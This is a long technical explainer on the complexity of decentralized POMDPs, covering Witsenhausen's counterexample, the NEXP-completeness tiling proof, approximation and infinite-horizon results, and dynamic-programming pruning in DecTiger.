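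In Witsenhausen's standard case, the best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96. Neither controller can lower this cost alone, because the best response to a linear rule is also linear. If controller 2 uses a linear rule, the cost is quadratic in U₁, so controller 1's best response is linear. If controller 1 uses a linear rule, X₁ is Gaussian, so controller 2's best estimate is linear. By changing both rules together, the controllers could get the cost below 0.37.

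### What sharing observations would change

How much of this goes away depends on what the agents share and when:

| Observations | Whose private observations must an agent estimate? | Can signalling help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared at once | Nobody's | No |
| Shared one step late | Its partners' latest observations | No |
| Shared two or more steps late | Everything its partners have not yet shared | Yes |
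| Private to agent 1 only | Agent 2 must estimate agent 1's | Yes, from agent 1 to agent 2 |

A planner that changes one agent's policy at a time can get stuck at a suboptimal joint policy even when the agents share their observations. For example, it can stop at 2 in the game with payoffs of 2 and 6, where there are no observations to share. But immediate sharing lets a planner avoid this with little computation, because the planner can compare whole joint actions at each joint history.

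When agents share their observations after a one-step delay, an agent's action first affects its partner's observations at the next step, by which time the partner knows what the agent had seen. *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing* (2011) therefore classes this arrangement as partially nested. Each agent must still choose a rule for acting on its latest private observation. In DecTiger, there are 81 joint decision rules for each shared history, and this number doesn't grow with time. With a two-step delay, an action can affect what the partner observes before the partner learns which observations prompted it, so signalling becomes useful again.

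If only agent 1 has private information, it knows agent 2's whole history and can predict agent 2's next action from agent 2's policy, so it only needs a belief about the state. The agents can then win the two-bit game every time if agent 2 always answers 0 and agent 1, which sees both bits, answers with their AND. *Decentralized Control of Two Agents with Nested Accessible Information* (2021) derives the form of optimal strategies for a class of two-agent problems with nested information.

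Controller 1 still has a reason to signal in this one-sided case. It acts only once in Witsenhausen's problem, so showing it Y afterwards would leave the problem unchanged. But if controller 2 also learns X₀, controller 1 need not act, controller 2 can subtract X₀ exactly, and the cost falls to zero.

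## How is the problem proved NEXP-complete, and what does that say about running time?

Private information makes a team's problem hard even when each agent acts only once. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (1982), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered two agents that each make one observation and then choose one action, without communicating. A table lists the acceptable pairs of actions for each pair of observations. The problem is to decide whether the agents can agree on rules that always produce an acceptable pair, which is impossible in the two-bit CHSH game, for example.

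### One decision each

If both agents have only two actions, a computer can answer the question in linear time. It picks an action for one observation and follows the consequences. In the CHSH game, assuming that agent 1 answers 0 to a 0 led to a contradiction. Assuming that it answers 1 to a 0 leads to another, so no perfect pair of rules exists. (This settles only whether the agents can succeed every time, not how often they can succeed at best.)

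The problem is already NP-complete with two actions for one agent and three for the other. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, add that it is NP-complete for three or more agents with two actions each.

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) describes a game that shows where the hardness comes from. The game is based on 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a logical formula, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z". A referee picks a random clause and shows it to agent 1, then picks one of the variables in that clause and shows it to agent 2. Agent 1 has to reply with values that make the clause true. Agent 2 replies with a value for its variable, and the two replies have to agree on that variable.

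Agent 2 doesn't know which clause agent 1 saw, so its local policy must give each variable the same value whatever the clause. That policy is an assignment for the whole formula. If the agents always win, agent 1's replies match the assignment on every clause, so the assignment satisfies the formula. Conversely, if a satisfying assignment exists, the agents can always win by memorising it. A planner that could tell whether the agents can always win could therefore solve 3-SAT. Agent 1 has seven possible replies to a clause in this game, while Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis use a more elaborate reduction that needs only three.

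Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, extended the result to control problems, proving that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. They also pointed out that a single step of decentralised control of a Markov process contains the one-shot team decision, so the general problem is NP-hard.

The one-shot problem is in NP because its input table has an entry for every pair of observations. A joint policy is shorter than that table, so a computer can check it quickly. A Dec-POMDP's input is more compact, since its tables describe only one step, but its policies cover exponentially many histories. Aaronson and colleagues describe the same effect in one-shot games, where replacing an explicit table with a short procedure that generates it raises the complexity from NP to NEXP.

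### The theorem

Bernstein and colleagues published the full theorem in 2002, and it covers any fixed number of agents, two or more. The input is a Dec-POMDP with a known starting state, a horizon T less than the number of states |S|, and a threshold K. Deciding whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least K is NEXP-complete. The problem remains NEXP-complete for Dec-MDPs.

In the 2000 version, Bernstein and colleagues proved NEXP-hardness for Dec-POMDPs with two agents, but for Dec-MDPs only with three or more. They turned a two-agent Dec-POMDP into a three-agent Dec-MDP by adding an agent that sees the whole state and has only one action. A two-agent Dec-MDP built this way starts from a single-agent POMDP, so the method proves only PSPACE-hardness for that case. The 2002 proof established NEXP-hardness for two-agent Dec-MDPs too. Dividing information between two agents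 is therefore enough to cause the difficulty, even when their combined observations reveal the whole state.

The condition T < |S| keeps the horizon from being much larger than the description of the model. Without it, a horizon of a million steps would take only seven digits to write down, and an agent with two possible observations would need a policy covering about 2^1,000,000 histories. The condition is needed only to show that the problem belongs to NEXP. The hardness result holds without it, since allowing longer horizons can't make the general problem easier.

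### Guess a policy, then check it

The problem belongs to NEXP because a joint policy that reaches the threshold can serve as the proof of a "yes" answer. Let N be the length of the input. An agent with at least two observations has fewer than |Ω|^T histories, and since |Ω| and T are both at most N, that is less than N^N, or 2^(N log N). A policy is therefore exponentially long at worst. A checker can follow it through every joint history, add up the expected reward and compare the total with K, which also takes exponential time. (Bernstein and colleagues do the check by converting the model and the policy into an MDP whose states are beliefs.)

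This argument says nothing about how to find the policy, and trying them all takes doubly exponential time.

### Tiling puzzles

To prove hardness, Bernstein and colleagues convert TILING, a known NEXP-complete problem, into a Dec-MDP. An instance of TILING consists of a board of n × n cells, a set of tile types, and two lists of permitted pairs, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical neighbours. The question is whether tiles can cover the board so that every pair of neighbours is permitted and a particular type, tile-0, is in the corner (0, 0). For example, if the types are black and white, neighbours have to differ and tile-0 is black, the only solution is a chessboard pattern.

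Other puzzles are much harder because a tiling can record a computation. Each row can show a computer's memory at one step, and the vertical rules can permit only the changes its program could make. Where the program has to guess, the rules permit more than one tile. Because n is written in binary, a few dozen digits can specify a board with room for billions of steps.

The 2000 proof uses the simpler version of the conversion. The environment picks two cells at random, one bit at a time, and shows each agent the coordinates of one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The reward is -1 if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same cell, and 0 otherwise. An agent's local policy has to name a tile for every cell it might see, so it amounts to a complete tiling. Because neither agent knows the other's cell, they can be sure of avoiding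 the penalty only if both use the same tiling and that tiling obeys every rule.

The environment checks the rules using a state that stores only a summary of how the two cells relate, and it updates that summary with each new pair of bits. A state that recorded both cells would have n⁴ possible values, which is more than a million for a 32 × 32 board. The puzzle's description gives the size of that board in six bits, and a conversion that runs in polynomial time can't write out exponentially many states.

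Suppose agent 1's cell is in column 11 and agent 2's is in column 12, both in row 6. In binary, the columns are 01011 and 01100. Reading from the right, the pairs of bits are (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0). Adding one to a binary number turns any 1s at the end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. A small automaton can therefore recognise adjacent columns by checking for any number of (1,0) pairs, then one (0,1), then only equal pairs. If all the row bits are equal as well, the cells are horizontal neighbours. The complete automaton needs only about (log n)² states.

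In a Dec-MDP, this summary would reveal too much to the agents. Their observations together must determine the state, so at least one agent would learn how the cells relate before naming a tile. If both agents knew their cells were neighbours, for example, they could name compatible tiles without following any overall tiling.

### The five phases

The 2002 version avoids this by working out how the cells relate only after the agents have named their tiles. By then the process has forgotten the cells, so the agents have to repeat the coordinates. On a 32 × 32 board, where each location takes ten bits, the process runs as follows:

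| Phase | Steps | What happens | When the team loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 1 | For each agent's future location, the process picks one of the ten bits and fixes its value | An agent does anything but wait |
| Generate | 11 | Each agent receives its location bit by bit, and the process remembers only the bits it selected | An agent does anything but wait |
| Query | 1 | Each agent names a tile for its location, and the process stores both tiles | An agent does not name a tile |
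| Echo | 10 | The agents repeat their locations bit by bit, and the automaton works out how they relate | An agent gets its selected bit wrong |
| Test | 1 | The process compares the stored tiles | The tiles break a rule that applies to the two locations |

Each part of the state is visible to at least one agent, as a Dec-MDP requires. Both agents see the phase, the step and the automaton's summary. Each sees the tile it named, but not its partner's. Agent 1 sees which bit of agent 2's location the process selected and that bit's value, and agent 2 sees the same for agent 1's location.

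The selected bits stop the agents from cheating in the echo phase. Without them, the agents could name any tiles they liked and then repeat the coordinates of two distant cells, so that no rule applied. Agent 1 doesn't know which of its own ten bits the process stores, so if it repeats one wrongly, there is a one in ten chance that the team loses 1. No reward is above zero, so the team can't recover that loss. Agent 2 knows which of agent 1's bits is stored, but it could tell agent 1 only by repeating some of its own bits wrongly, which carries the same risk.

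### From a perfect score to a tiling

The threshold K is 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can reach the threshold by memorising the solution, naming tiles from it and repeating their locations correctly. For the other direction, Bernstein and colleagues start with any joint policy whose expected reward is 0 and prove three claims about it:

1. The agents always repeat their locations correctly. Suppose that agent 1 could get a bit wrong, and consider the first time it does so. Agent 1 would have seen exactly the same things if the process had selected that bit, so the team would lose 1 with some positive probability. Its expected reward would then be below 0.

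2. Whenever an agent's cell might be the same as its partner's, its choice of tile depends only on the cell. If the one bit that agent 1 sees of agent 2's location differs from its own, agent 1 knows that the cells are different and has some freedom in what it names. If the bit matches, the cells might be the same, and Bernstein and colleagues call the query "dangerous" to agent 1. Take any dangerous query to agent 1 about some cell and any dangerous query to agent 2 about the same cell. The two can occur together, and then the test requires the same tile from both agents. Since this applies to every such pair of queries, each cell has one tile, whichever agent names it and whichever bit it has seen.

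3. These tiles solve the puzzle. Horizontal neighbours are in the same row, so their locations share all their row bits. If the process selects one of those bits for both agents, both queries are dangerous, and the test compares the tiles from claim 2. An incompatible pair would cost the team 1 with positive probability. The same reasoning applies to vertical neighbours, which share their column bits, and to the corner.

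The agents can therefore reach an expected reward of 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An efficient algorithm for two-agent Dec-MDPs would give efficient algorithms for TILING and every other problem in NEXP.

A flawed tiling can score almost as well as a flawless one. Suppose both agents use the same tiling of a 32 × 32 board, and its only flaw is one incompatible pair of horizontal neighbours. The team loses only if agent 1 gets the left-hand cell and agent 2 the right-hand one, which happens once in 1,048,576 runs on average, so the expected reward is about −0.000001 instead of 0. The proof therefore shows that exact answers are hard to find, but leaves open whether approximate ones are easier.

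### A short horizon and a large board

The select, query and test phases take one step each, the generate phase takes 2 log n + 1 steps, and the echo phase takes 2 log n. The horizon is therefore

T = 4 log n + 4

with logarithms to base 2. Turning this round, a horizon of T steps is enough for a board with 2^((T − 4)/2) cells. With two tile types, the number of possible tilings is 2 to the power of the number of cells:

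| Horizon | Board | Cells | Possible tilings with two tile types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 × 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 16 | 8 × 8 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 20 | 16 × 16 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 24 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 28 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | about 1.0 × 10^1233 |

Four extra steps quadruple the number of cells, so the number of possible tilings grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. In the 24-step problem, an agent receives only ten bits of location, but its policy has to assign a tile to each of the 1,024 cells those bits might specify.

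The tiling problem is hard because tilings can represent any computation in NEXP, including those with no known shortcut. The number of possible tilings alone doesn't make it hard, since the chessboard puzzle has just as many and its solution is obvious.

### Questioning two provers separately

Complexity theorists had already studied how much can be checked by comparing the answers of two separated parties. In a two-prover interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions two provers with unlimited computing power. The provers can't communicate with each other, and both try to convince the verifier that the answer to a problem is "yes", whether or not it is. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that such a verifier can check "yes" answers to exactly the problems in NEXP.

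The provers correspond to the agents in a Dec-POMDP, their strategies to local policies, and the verifier to the environment. The argument that two-prover proofs stay within NEXP is much like the one for Dec-POMDPs. A nondeterministic machine guesses both strategies, then checks them against every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses.

A verifier with one prover can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, and adding a second prover extends this to NEXP, just as adding a second agent takes the threshold question from PSPACE-complete to NEXP-complete. A lone prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. With two provers, the verifier can ask one prover all its questions, then repeat one of them, chosen at random, to the other, which doesn't know what else the verifier asked. If the first prover has been adapting its answers, the two may disagree. Babai and colleagues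 describe how repeating this check enough times makes the chance of undetected cheating exponentially small. To avoid being caught, the provers have to agree in advance on a fixed answer to every possible question, much as the agents have to agree on a tiling.

A two-prover proof, however, has to expose false claims with high probability, while the tiling construction only has to make the expected reward slightly negative. Babai and colleagues therefore need a considerably more complex construction, including a way to turn logical formulas into polynomials so that a single error spreads to most of the values the verifier might check.

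Bernstein and colleagues trace this jump in complexity further back, to 1979, when Gary Peterson and John Reif showed that games pitting one player against a team of two who can't communicate with each other also capture NEXP.

### What follows about running time

Since P is smaller than NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. The proof does not rely on any assumption about P and NP. Nobody has such a proof for single-agent POMDPs, because P and PSPACE might be equal.

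A stronger lower bound follows because EXP lies inside NEXP, which makes every NEXP-hard problem EXP-hard too. The time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, then implies that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP with a description of length N within 2^(N^c) steps.

Whether exponential time is enough to solve Dec-POMDPs remains open. Bernstein and colleagues show that if EXP differs from NEXP, the problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case, meaning that for every constant k, no algorithm solves all instances within 2^(N^k) steps. A proof that the two classes differ would also show that P differs from NP, because P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note.

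If P = NP, then every problem in NEXP is also in EXP. The proof uses a technique called padding, which adds exponentially many meaningless symbols to the problem's input. A checker that takes exponential time in the length of the original input takes only polynomial time in the length of the padded one, so the padded problem is in NP. If P = NP, an ordinary algorithm can therefore solve the padded problem in polynomial time, which is exponential time in the length of the original input.

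P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. A proof that EXP and NEXP differ would also show that P and NP differ, so nobody had proved that either. A proof in November 2026 settled an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but not P versus NP itself. It shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

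Saying that a problem needs doubly exponential time is a stronger claim than saying it needs more than exponential time. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that exact algorithms would "most likely" need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Exhaustive search shows that this much time is enough, but nobody has proved that it is necessary. Even a proof that EXP differs from NEXP wouldn't settle the question. A running time of 2^(N^(log N)), for example, eventually exceeds 2^(N^k) for every constant k, but it grows far more slowly than 2^(2^N). A proof that Dec-POMDPs need doubly exponential time would, however, separate EXP from NEXP, and so P from NP.

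One might hope to close the gap with a stronger assumption. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT with *v* variables takes at least 2^(cv) steps for some constant c > 0, so that no algorithm could do fundamentally better than trying every assignment. Scaled up to NEXP, the corresponding assumption would be that some problems with a checking time of 2^N require about 2^(c·2^N) steps to solve. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. The post also describes a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out. If a computer can check a proof in *t* steps, an ordinary algorithm can decide whether a valid proof exists within

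2^(O(t (log log t)³ / √(log t)))

steps. With t = 2^N, the exponent becomes roughly 2^N · (log N)³ / √N, instead of 2^N for exhaustive search. This disproves the scaled-up assumption too, but the new bound is still doubly exponential, since dividing 2^N by something smaller than √N barely slows its growth. Problems in NEXP could still require 2^(2^(cN)) steps for some smaller constant c.

The new simulation does not directly provide a faster planner for Dec-POMDPs either. Its running time depends on the time needed to check a policy. With two agents, the checker must consider pairs of local histories, so the checking time grows roughly as the square of the policy's length. The simulation would therefore take longer than trying every policy.

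All these lower bounds concern the hardest cases in a family of increasingly large models. In the tiling construction, the model's description grows with the horizon. The theorem gives no lower bound on the time needed to solve a single fixed model, such as the two-state DecTiger, as its horizon increases.

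## Do approximate answers or an unlimited horizon make the problem easier?

Allowing a small error doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty, even though the tiling proof depends on telling a perfect joint policy from one that almost never fails. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) that approximation leaves some of the complexity bounds for teams unchanged. For Dec-POMDPs, Seuken and Zilberstein state in *Formal models and algorithms for decentralized decision making under uncertainty* (2008) that finding even an epsilon-optimal joint policy is NEXP-hard if policies can depend on whole histories.

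### Hardness within epsilon

A planner with absolute error ε must return a joint policy π with V(π) ≥ V* − ε, where V* is the value of the best joint policy. To prove that this is hard, we need models whose best value is more than ε lower when the answer to the tiling problem is "no" than when it is "yes". The original tiling construction doesn't provide this gap, because a single flaw in the tiling lowers the team's value only slightly.

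Rabinovich and colleagues represent the agents as provers in a multi-prover interactive proof, where the gap is much wider. The verifier always accepts a true claim if the provers play well, and it accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3. Suppose the team earns 1 when the verifier accepts. Then V* is 1 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. A joint policy within 0.5 of the best earns at least 0.5 in the first case and at most 1/3 in the second, so its value reveals the answer. (As in the tiling proof, the model's states can't record everything, so turning a verifier into a Dec-POMDP takes further care.)

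Large penalties are a simpler way to create a gap between the best rewards for solvable and unsolvable puzzles. Take the version of the tiling problem in which each agent names one tile, and raise the penalty from 1 to 2²¹ (about two million). If the puzzle has no solution, every joint policy fails on at least one of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of cells, so its expected reward is −2 or lower. If the puzzle has a solution, the best expected reward is 0, and any policy within 1 of the best earns at least −1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 is therefore no easier than finding an exact answer. The larger penalty takes only 22 binary digits to write, and doubling the width of the board adds four more. Goldsmith and Mundhenk use the same method in *Competition Adds Complexity*, with a penalty of 2^(2k+2) on a board of 2^k × 2^k cells.

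An absolute error means little without the scale of the rewards, so we could equally keep the penalty at 1 and ask for an error below 1/2,000,000.

It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate V* to within a given ε on every Dec-POMDP, and this needs no unproved assumption. Finding a good policy is slightly different, because the planner must still evaluate the policy to estimate V*, which can take exponential time. If EXP differs from NEXP, no exponential-time planner can guarantee an ε-optimal policy on every problem. Oliehoek and colleagues write in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* that, under this assumption, any method with such a guarantee must take doubly exponential time. As with exact planning, the assumption alone doesn't imply that.

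### Good results without a guarantee

The models that make approximation hard may never arise in practice. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken, 2012) acknowledges that approximation is hard but reports that approximate planners do surprisingly well on benchmarks. Particular domains can also be easier on average than in the worst case. Allen and Zilberstein examined two restricted kinds of Dec-MDP that experiments had suggested might be such domains, and proved in *Complexity of Decentralized Control* that both are still NEXP-complete.

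A planner can also find a policy first and then try to prove that it is epsilon-optimal, by computing an upper bound U on V* and checking that the policy's value is at least U − ε. It is hard to find a bound that is both quick to compute and tight. In two-step DecTiger, listening twice is optimal, but the centralised bound is 14.815 above its value. Oliehoek and colleagues found quickly computed bounds of this kind too loose to be helpful. Comparing approximate planners with one another doesn't prove that a policy is epsilon-optimal, because all of them may have missed the same better policy.

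### Why the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable

Some teams have no natural stopping time. To keep their total reward finite, planners usually multiply the reward at step *t* by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, **a**₀) + γ R(s₁, **a**₁) + γ² R(s₂, **a**₂) + … | b₀, π ]

With an unlimited horizon, the threshold question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this for single-agent POMDPs in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. The result extends to Dec-POMDPs because we can turn any POMDP into one by adding a second agent with one action and one observation. If the second agent observes the state instead, the model is a Dec-MDP, so the question is undecidable for Dec-MDPs too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision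 Process?* (2026) still lists the infinite-horizon problems as undecidable.

The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of letters and moves at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. The problem is to decide whether any string takes it to an accepting state with probability above some threshold. An agent that observes nothing faces the same problem, since its policy is a string of actions. The string can be any length, so it can record every step of a program's run, and the automaton can make random checks that each step follows from the one before. A method that always solved the problem could therefore tell whether any given program eventually halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

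Without discounting, approximation doesn't help either, because no algorithm can reliably distinguish probabilistic automata that accept some strings with probability as close to 1 as we like from those that accept every string with probability at most 1/2.

### What discounting changes

With discounting, rewards in the distant future hardly matter, so a planner that accepts a small error can stop at a finite horizon. Let *c* be the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. Whatever the agents do after the first ℓ steps, it can change the total by at most

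c γ^ℓ + c γ^(ℓ+1) + c γ^(ℓ+2) + … = c γ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

For this to be at most ε, we need γ^ℓ ≤ (1 − γ)ε / c. Taking logarithms to base γ reverses the inequality, because γ is less than 1, so the shortest sufficient horizon is

ℓ = ⌈ log_γ( (1 − γ)ε / c ) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, use a cut-off of this form. An optimal joint policy for the first ℓ steps, followed by any actions at all, is epsilon-optimal for the infinite horizon.

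Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. Then γ^ℓ has to be at most 0.01. After 43 steps, the remaining rewards could still add up to 0.108, but after 44 steps they can add up to at most 0.097, so the cut-off is 44 steps. The total reward can be at most 10, so an error of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum.

| Discount factor | Epsilon | Cut-off | Histories per agent with two observations |
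|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 steps | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44 steps | about 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 66 steps | about 7.4 × 10^19 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 688 steps | about 1.3 × 10^207 |

The problem is now finite rather than undecidable, but it is still far too large to solve by enumeration. For two agents with only two actions and two observations each, the number of joint policies over 44 steps has more than ten trillion digits.

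The cut-off also shows that, under discounting, the undecidability comes from cases where V* equals the threshold K exactly. A planner with unlimited time could solve longer and longer horizons, giving upper and lower bounds that converge on V*. If V* differs from K, the bounds eventually show which is larger. If V* equals K, the search never ends, and no other algorithm can recognise all such ties.

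Discounting doesn't remove the NEXP-hardness of approximation. In the tiling problem on a 32 × 32 board, the agents name their tiles after 20 steps, when a discount factor of 0.9 has shrunk the penalty to about 12% of its original size. Making the penalty nine times larger from the start more than offsets this.

### Agents with limited memory

A planner can avoid exponentially long policies by limiting what each agent remembers. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states, called nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and the agent's next observation determines which node it moves to. The following controller repeats the three-step DecTiger policy indefinitely:

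| Node | Action | Next node after "left" | Next node after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listen | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Listen | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Listen | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | Open the right door | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Listen | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Open the left door | 1 | 1 |

If both agents use this controller and γ is 0.9, their expected reward is about 13.45. With only one node each, they can't respond to what they hear, so the best they can do is listen for ever, which gives a total of −20.

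Evaluating a pair of controllers is easy. Their value satisfies

V(s, **q**) = R(s, **a**) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, **a**) · Pr(**o** | **a**, s′) · V(s′, **q**′)

where **q** is the agents' current pair of nodes, **a** is the joint action they prescribe and **q**′ is the pair they lead to after **o**. This gives one linear equation for each state and pair of nodes, or 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 equations in the example.

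Finding a small controller is in NP rather than NEXP, because small controllers are short and easy to check. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove this for agents that remember only their latest observation and act for a number of steps equal to the length of the model's description. Deciding whether such a team can achieve a positive expected reward is NP-complete, as it is for a single agent. Guessing a controller and checking it also puts the threshold question for deterministic controllers in NP, as long as the number of nodes is at most polynomial in the length of the input. The question is NP-hard if the number of nodes is part of the input, because a controller with K nodes can store any list of K actions, and finding the best list for an agent that observes nothing is already NP-hard.

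Accepting approximate answers doesn't make these smaller problems easy either. Lusena, Mundhenk and Goldsmith prove in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value for a single agent that remembers only its latest observation. Even finding a policy that does at least as well as the average is that hard, because in the models they construct, only the optimal policies reach the average.

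Limiting memory can make randomness useful. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) explain in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that an agent that has forgotten its past can get stuck repeating bad actions, and a random action can break the loop. But the complexity of optimising the probabilities is harder to classify. For a single agent with a one-node controller, the threshold question is NP-hard and in PSPACE, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. It is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem for which nobody has found short, checkable proofs. For a fixed number of agents with randomised controllers of a given size, the question is also in PSPACE, because a planner can write it as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

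Agents with limited memory can also benefit from sharing a source of randomness. In an example from Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, two agents without memory each choose A or B and can't tell which of two states they are in. Choosing independently with equal probabilities, they lose R/2 per step on average, and no independent policy does better from both states. If they use a shared coin to choose the same action each time, they average 0, even though the coin gives them no information about the state. Larger controllers can always match the value of controllers that share a coin, but the paper leaves open how much larger they have to be.

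When controllers are limited to a small fixed size, the best one may be much worse than the best policy. In the tiling problem on a 32 × 32 board, an agent needs 1,024 nodes just to remember which cell it has. Over an infinite horizon, an optimal policy may need infinitely many nodes. A finite controller can come within any positive ε of the optimal value, because it can store the whole policy up to the cut-off. With 44 steps and two observations, however, storing the policy this way takes about 18 trillion nodes per agent.

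### Two competing teams

Competition can raise the complexity further. Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider two teams of equal size, each with at least two agents. They ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does. They prove that this question is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP machine can solve with an oracle that instantly answers questions in NP.

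To answer the question, the machine guesses the first team's policies, which may be exponentially long. It then builds a larger game in which only the second team acts and every state records the full history, so the second team's policies need no memory. The machine uses the oracle to check whether any of these policies leaves a member of the first team without a positive expected reward. In the cooperative problem, the machine only has to compute the value of the policies it guessed.

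Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove hardness by adding an opposing team to the tiling puzzle. The first team needs a valid tiling whose last row is not the first row of any valid tiling. The second team tries to find a valid tiling that starts with that row. Each team needs two members because a lone agent would see every location being queried and could invent tiles to suit. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, notes that their proof left open the cases where a team has only one member. Allen also studies a milder competition in which the first team has to succeed only when its opponents also expect a positive reward. That version is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size.

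Nobody has proved that NEXP^NP is larger than NEXP. If P = NP, both classes equal EXP, so a proof that competition makes the problem strictly harder would also prove that P differs from NP.

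## How do dynamic programming and integer programming find an optimal joint policy?

Despite the worst-case results, planners can solve many small problems exactly. Dynamic programming builds policies from the last step backwards and discards partial policies that aren't needed for an optimal one. Integer programming turns the problem into a list of equations, which a general-purpose solver then searches for a solution.

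### Building policy trees from the last step

Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein introduced the dynamic programming method in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2004). The method finds an optimal joint policy when the agents share a reward, and it also applies to agents with different rewards.

The method represents each local policy as a tree. With one step left to go, a tree is a single action. The planner then adds one step at a time:

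1. **Back up.** For each agent, build every tree of depth t + 1 that starts with some action and continues, after each observation, with one of the agent's current trees of depth *t*.
2. **Evaluate.** Compute the value of each new tree for every state and every combination of trees that the other agents might follow.
3. **Prune.** Delete any tree that the agent can do without. Keep going round the agents until there is nothing left to delete.

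For two agents with trees q₁ and q₂, the value in step 2 is V(q₁, q₂, s), which equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of the subtrees that the agents move to after their observations. The planner computed those subtrees' values in the previous round. Once the trees are *h* steps deep, it evaluates each surviving combination from b₀ and picks the best.

The difficult part is deciding what an agent can do without. A planner that works backwards doesn't yet know what the agents will have done or observed by the time they reach these trees. It therefore considers every belief the agent could hold about the state and about the trees its partners will follow from then on. (The beliefs in Nair and colleagues' method cover the partners' past observations instead, which is possible because that method fixes the partners' policies first.)

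To test a tree *q*, the planner looks for a belief *b* at which *q* is better than all of the agent's other trees. It solves this linear program:

maximise ε subject to

Σ b(s, q₋ᵢ) V(q, q₋ᵢ, s) ≥ Σ b(s, q₋ᵢ) V(q̂, q₋ᵢ, s) + ε for every other tree q̂ of agent *i*

Σ b(s, q₋ᵢ) = 1 and every b(s, q₋ᵢ) ≥ 0

Here q₋ᵢ is the other agents' trees, and the sums run over all states and all combinations of those trees. The solver chooses *b* and ε. If the largest possible ε is zero or less, *q* is never strictly better than all the alternatives, and the planner deletes it. Planners for single-agent POMDPs already used the same test, with beliefs over only the state, as Bernstein and colleagues explain in their work on policy iteration.

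Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual tests whether some random mixture of the other trees does at least as well as *q* in every state and against every combination of partners' trees. If one does, a planner can delete *q* even if no single tree always matches it.

The dual also shows why pruning is safe. If a longer policy contains *q*, replacing *q* with the mixture can't lower the team's expected reward, whatever the other agents do. As with any randomised policy, the agent can then replace the mixture with the best tree in it. At least one optimal joint policy therefore remains after every deletion. Deleting one agent's trees also leaves its partners with fewer possibilities to prepare for, which may make more of their own trees unnecessary.

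### Pruning in DecTiger

Each agent in DecTiger starts with three one-step trees: listen, open left and open right. Each is the best choice at some belief, so pruning removes none of them. The next backup therefore creates all 27 two-step trees for each agent, as Karabulut and Braun note.

Pruning removes 12 of these. After an agent opens a door, the next sound carries no information. For example, the tree "open left, then listen after hearing 'left' but open right after hearing 'right'" has exactly the same value as tossing a coin between "open left, then listen" and "open left, then open right". Of the nine trees that start by opening a given door, only the three that ignore the sound are needed. All nine trees that start with listening remain, which leaves 15.

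The same argument applies at every depth. If *k* trees survive one round, at most k² + 2k survive the next:

| Depth | All possible trees per agent | Trees built from survivors | Trees kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
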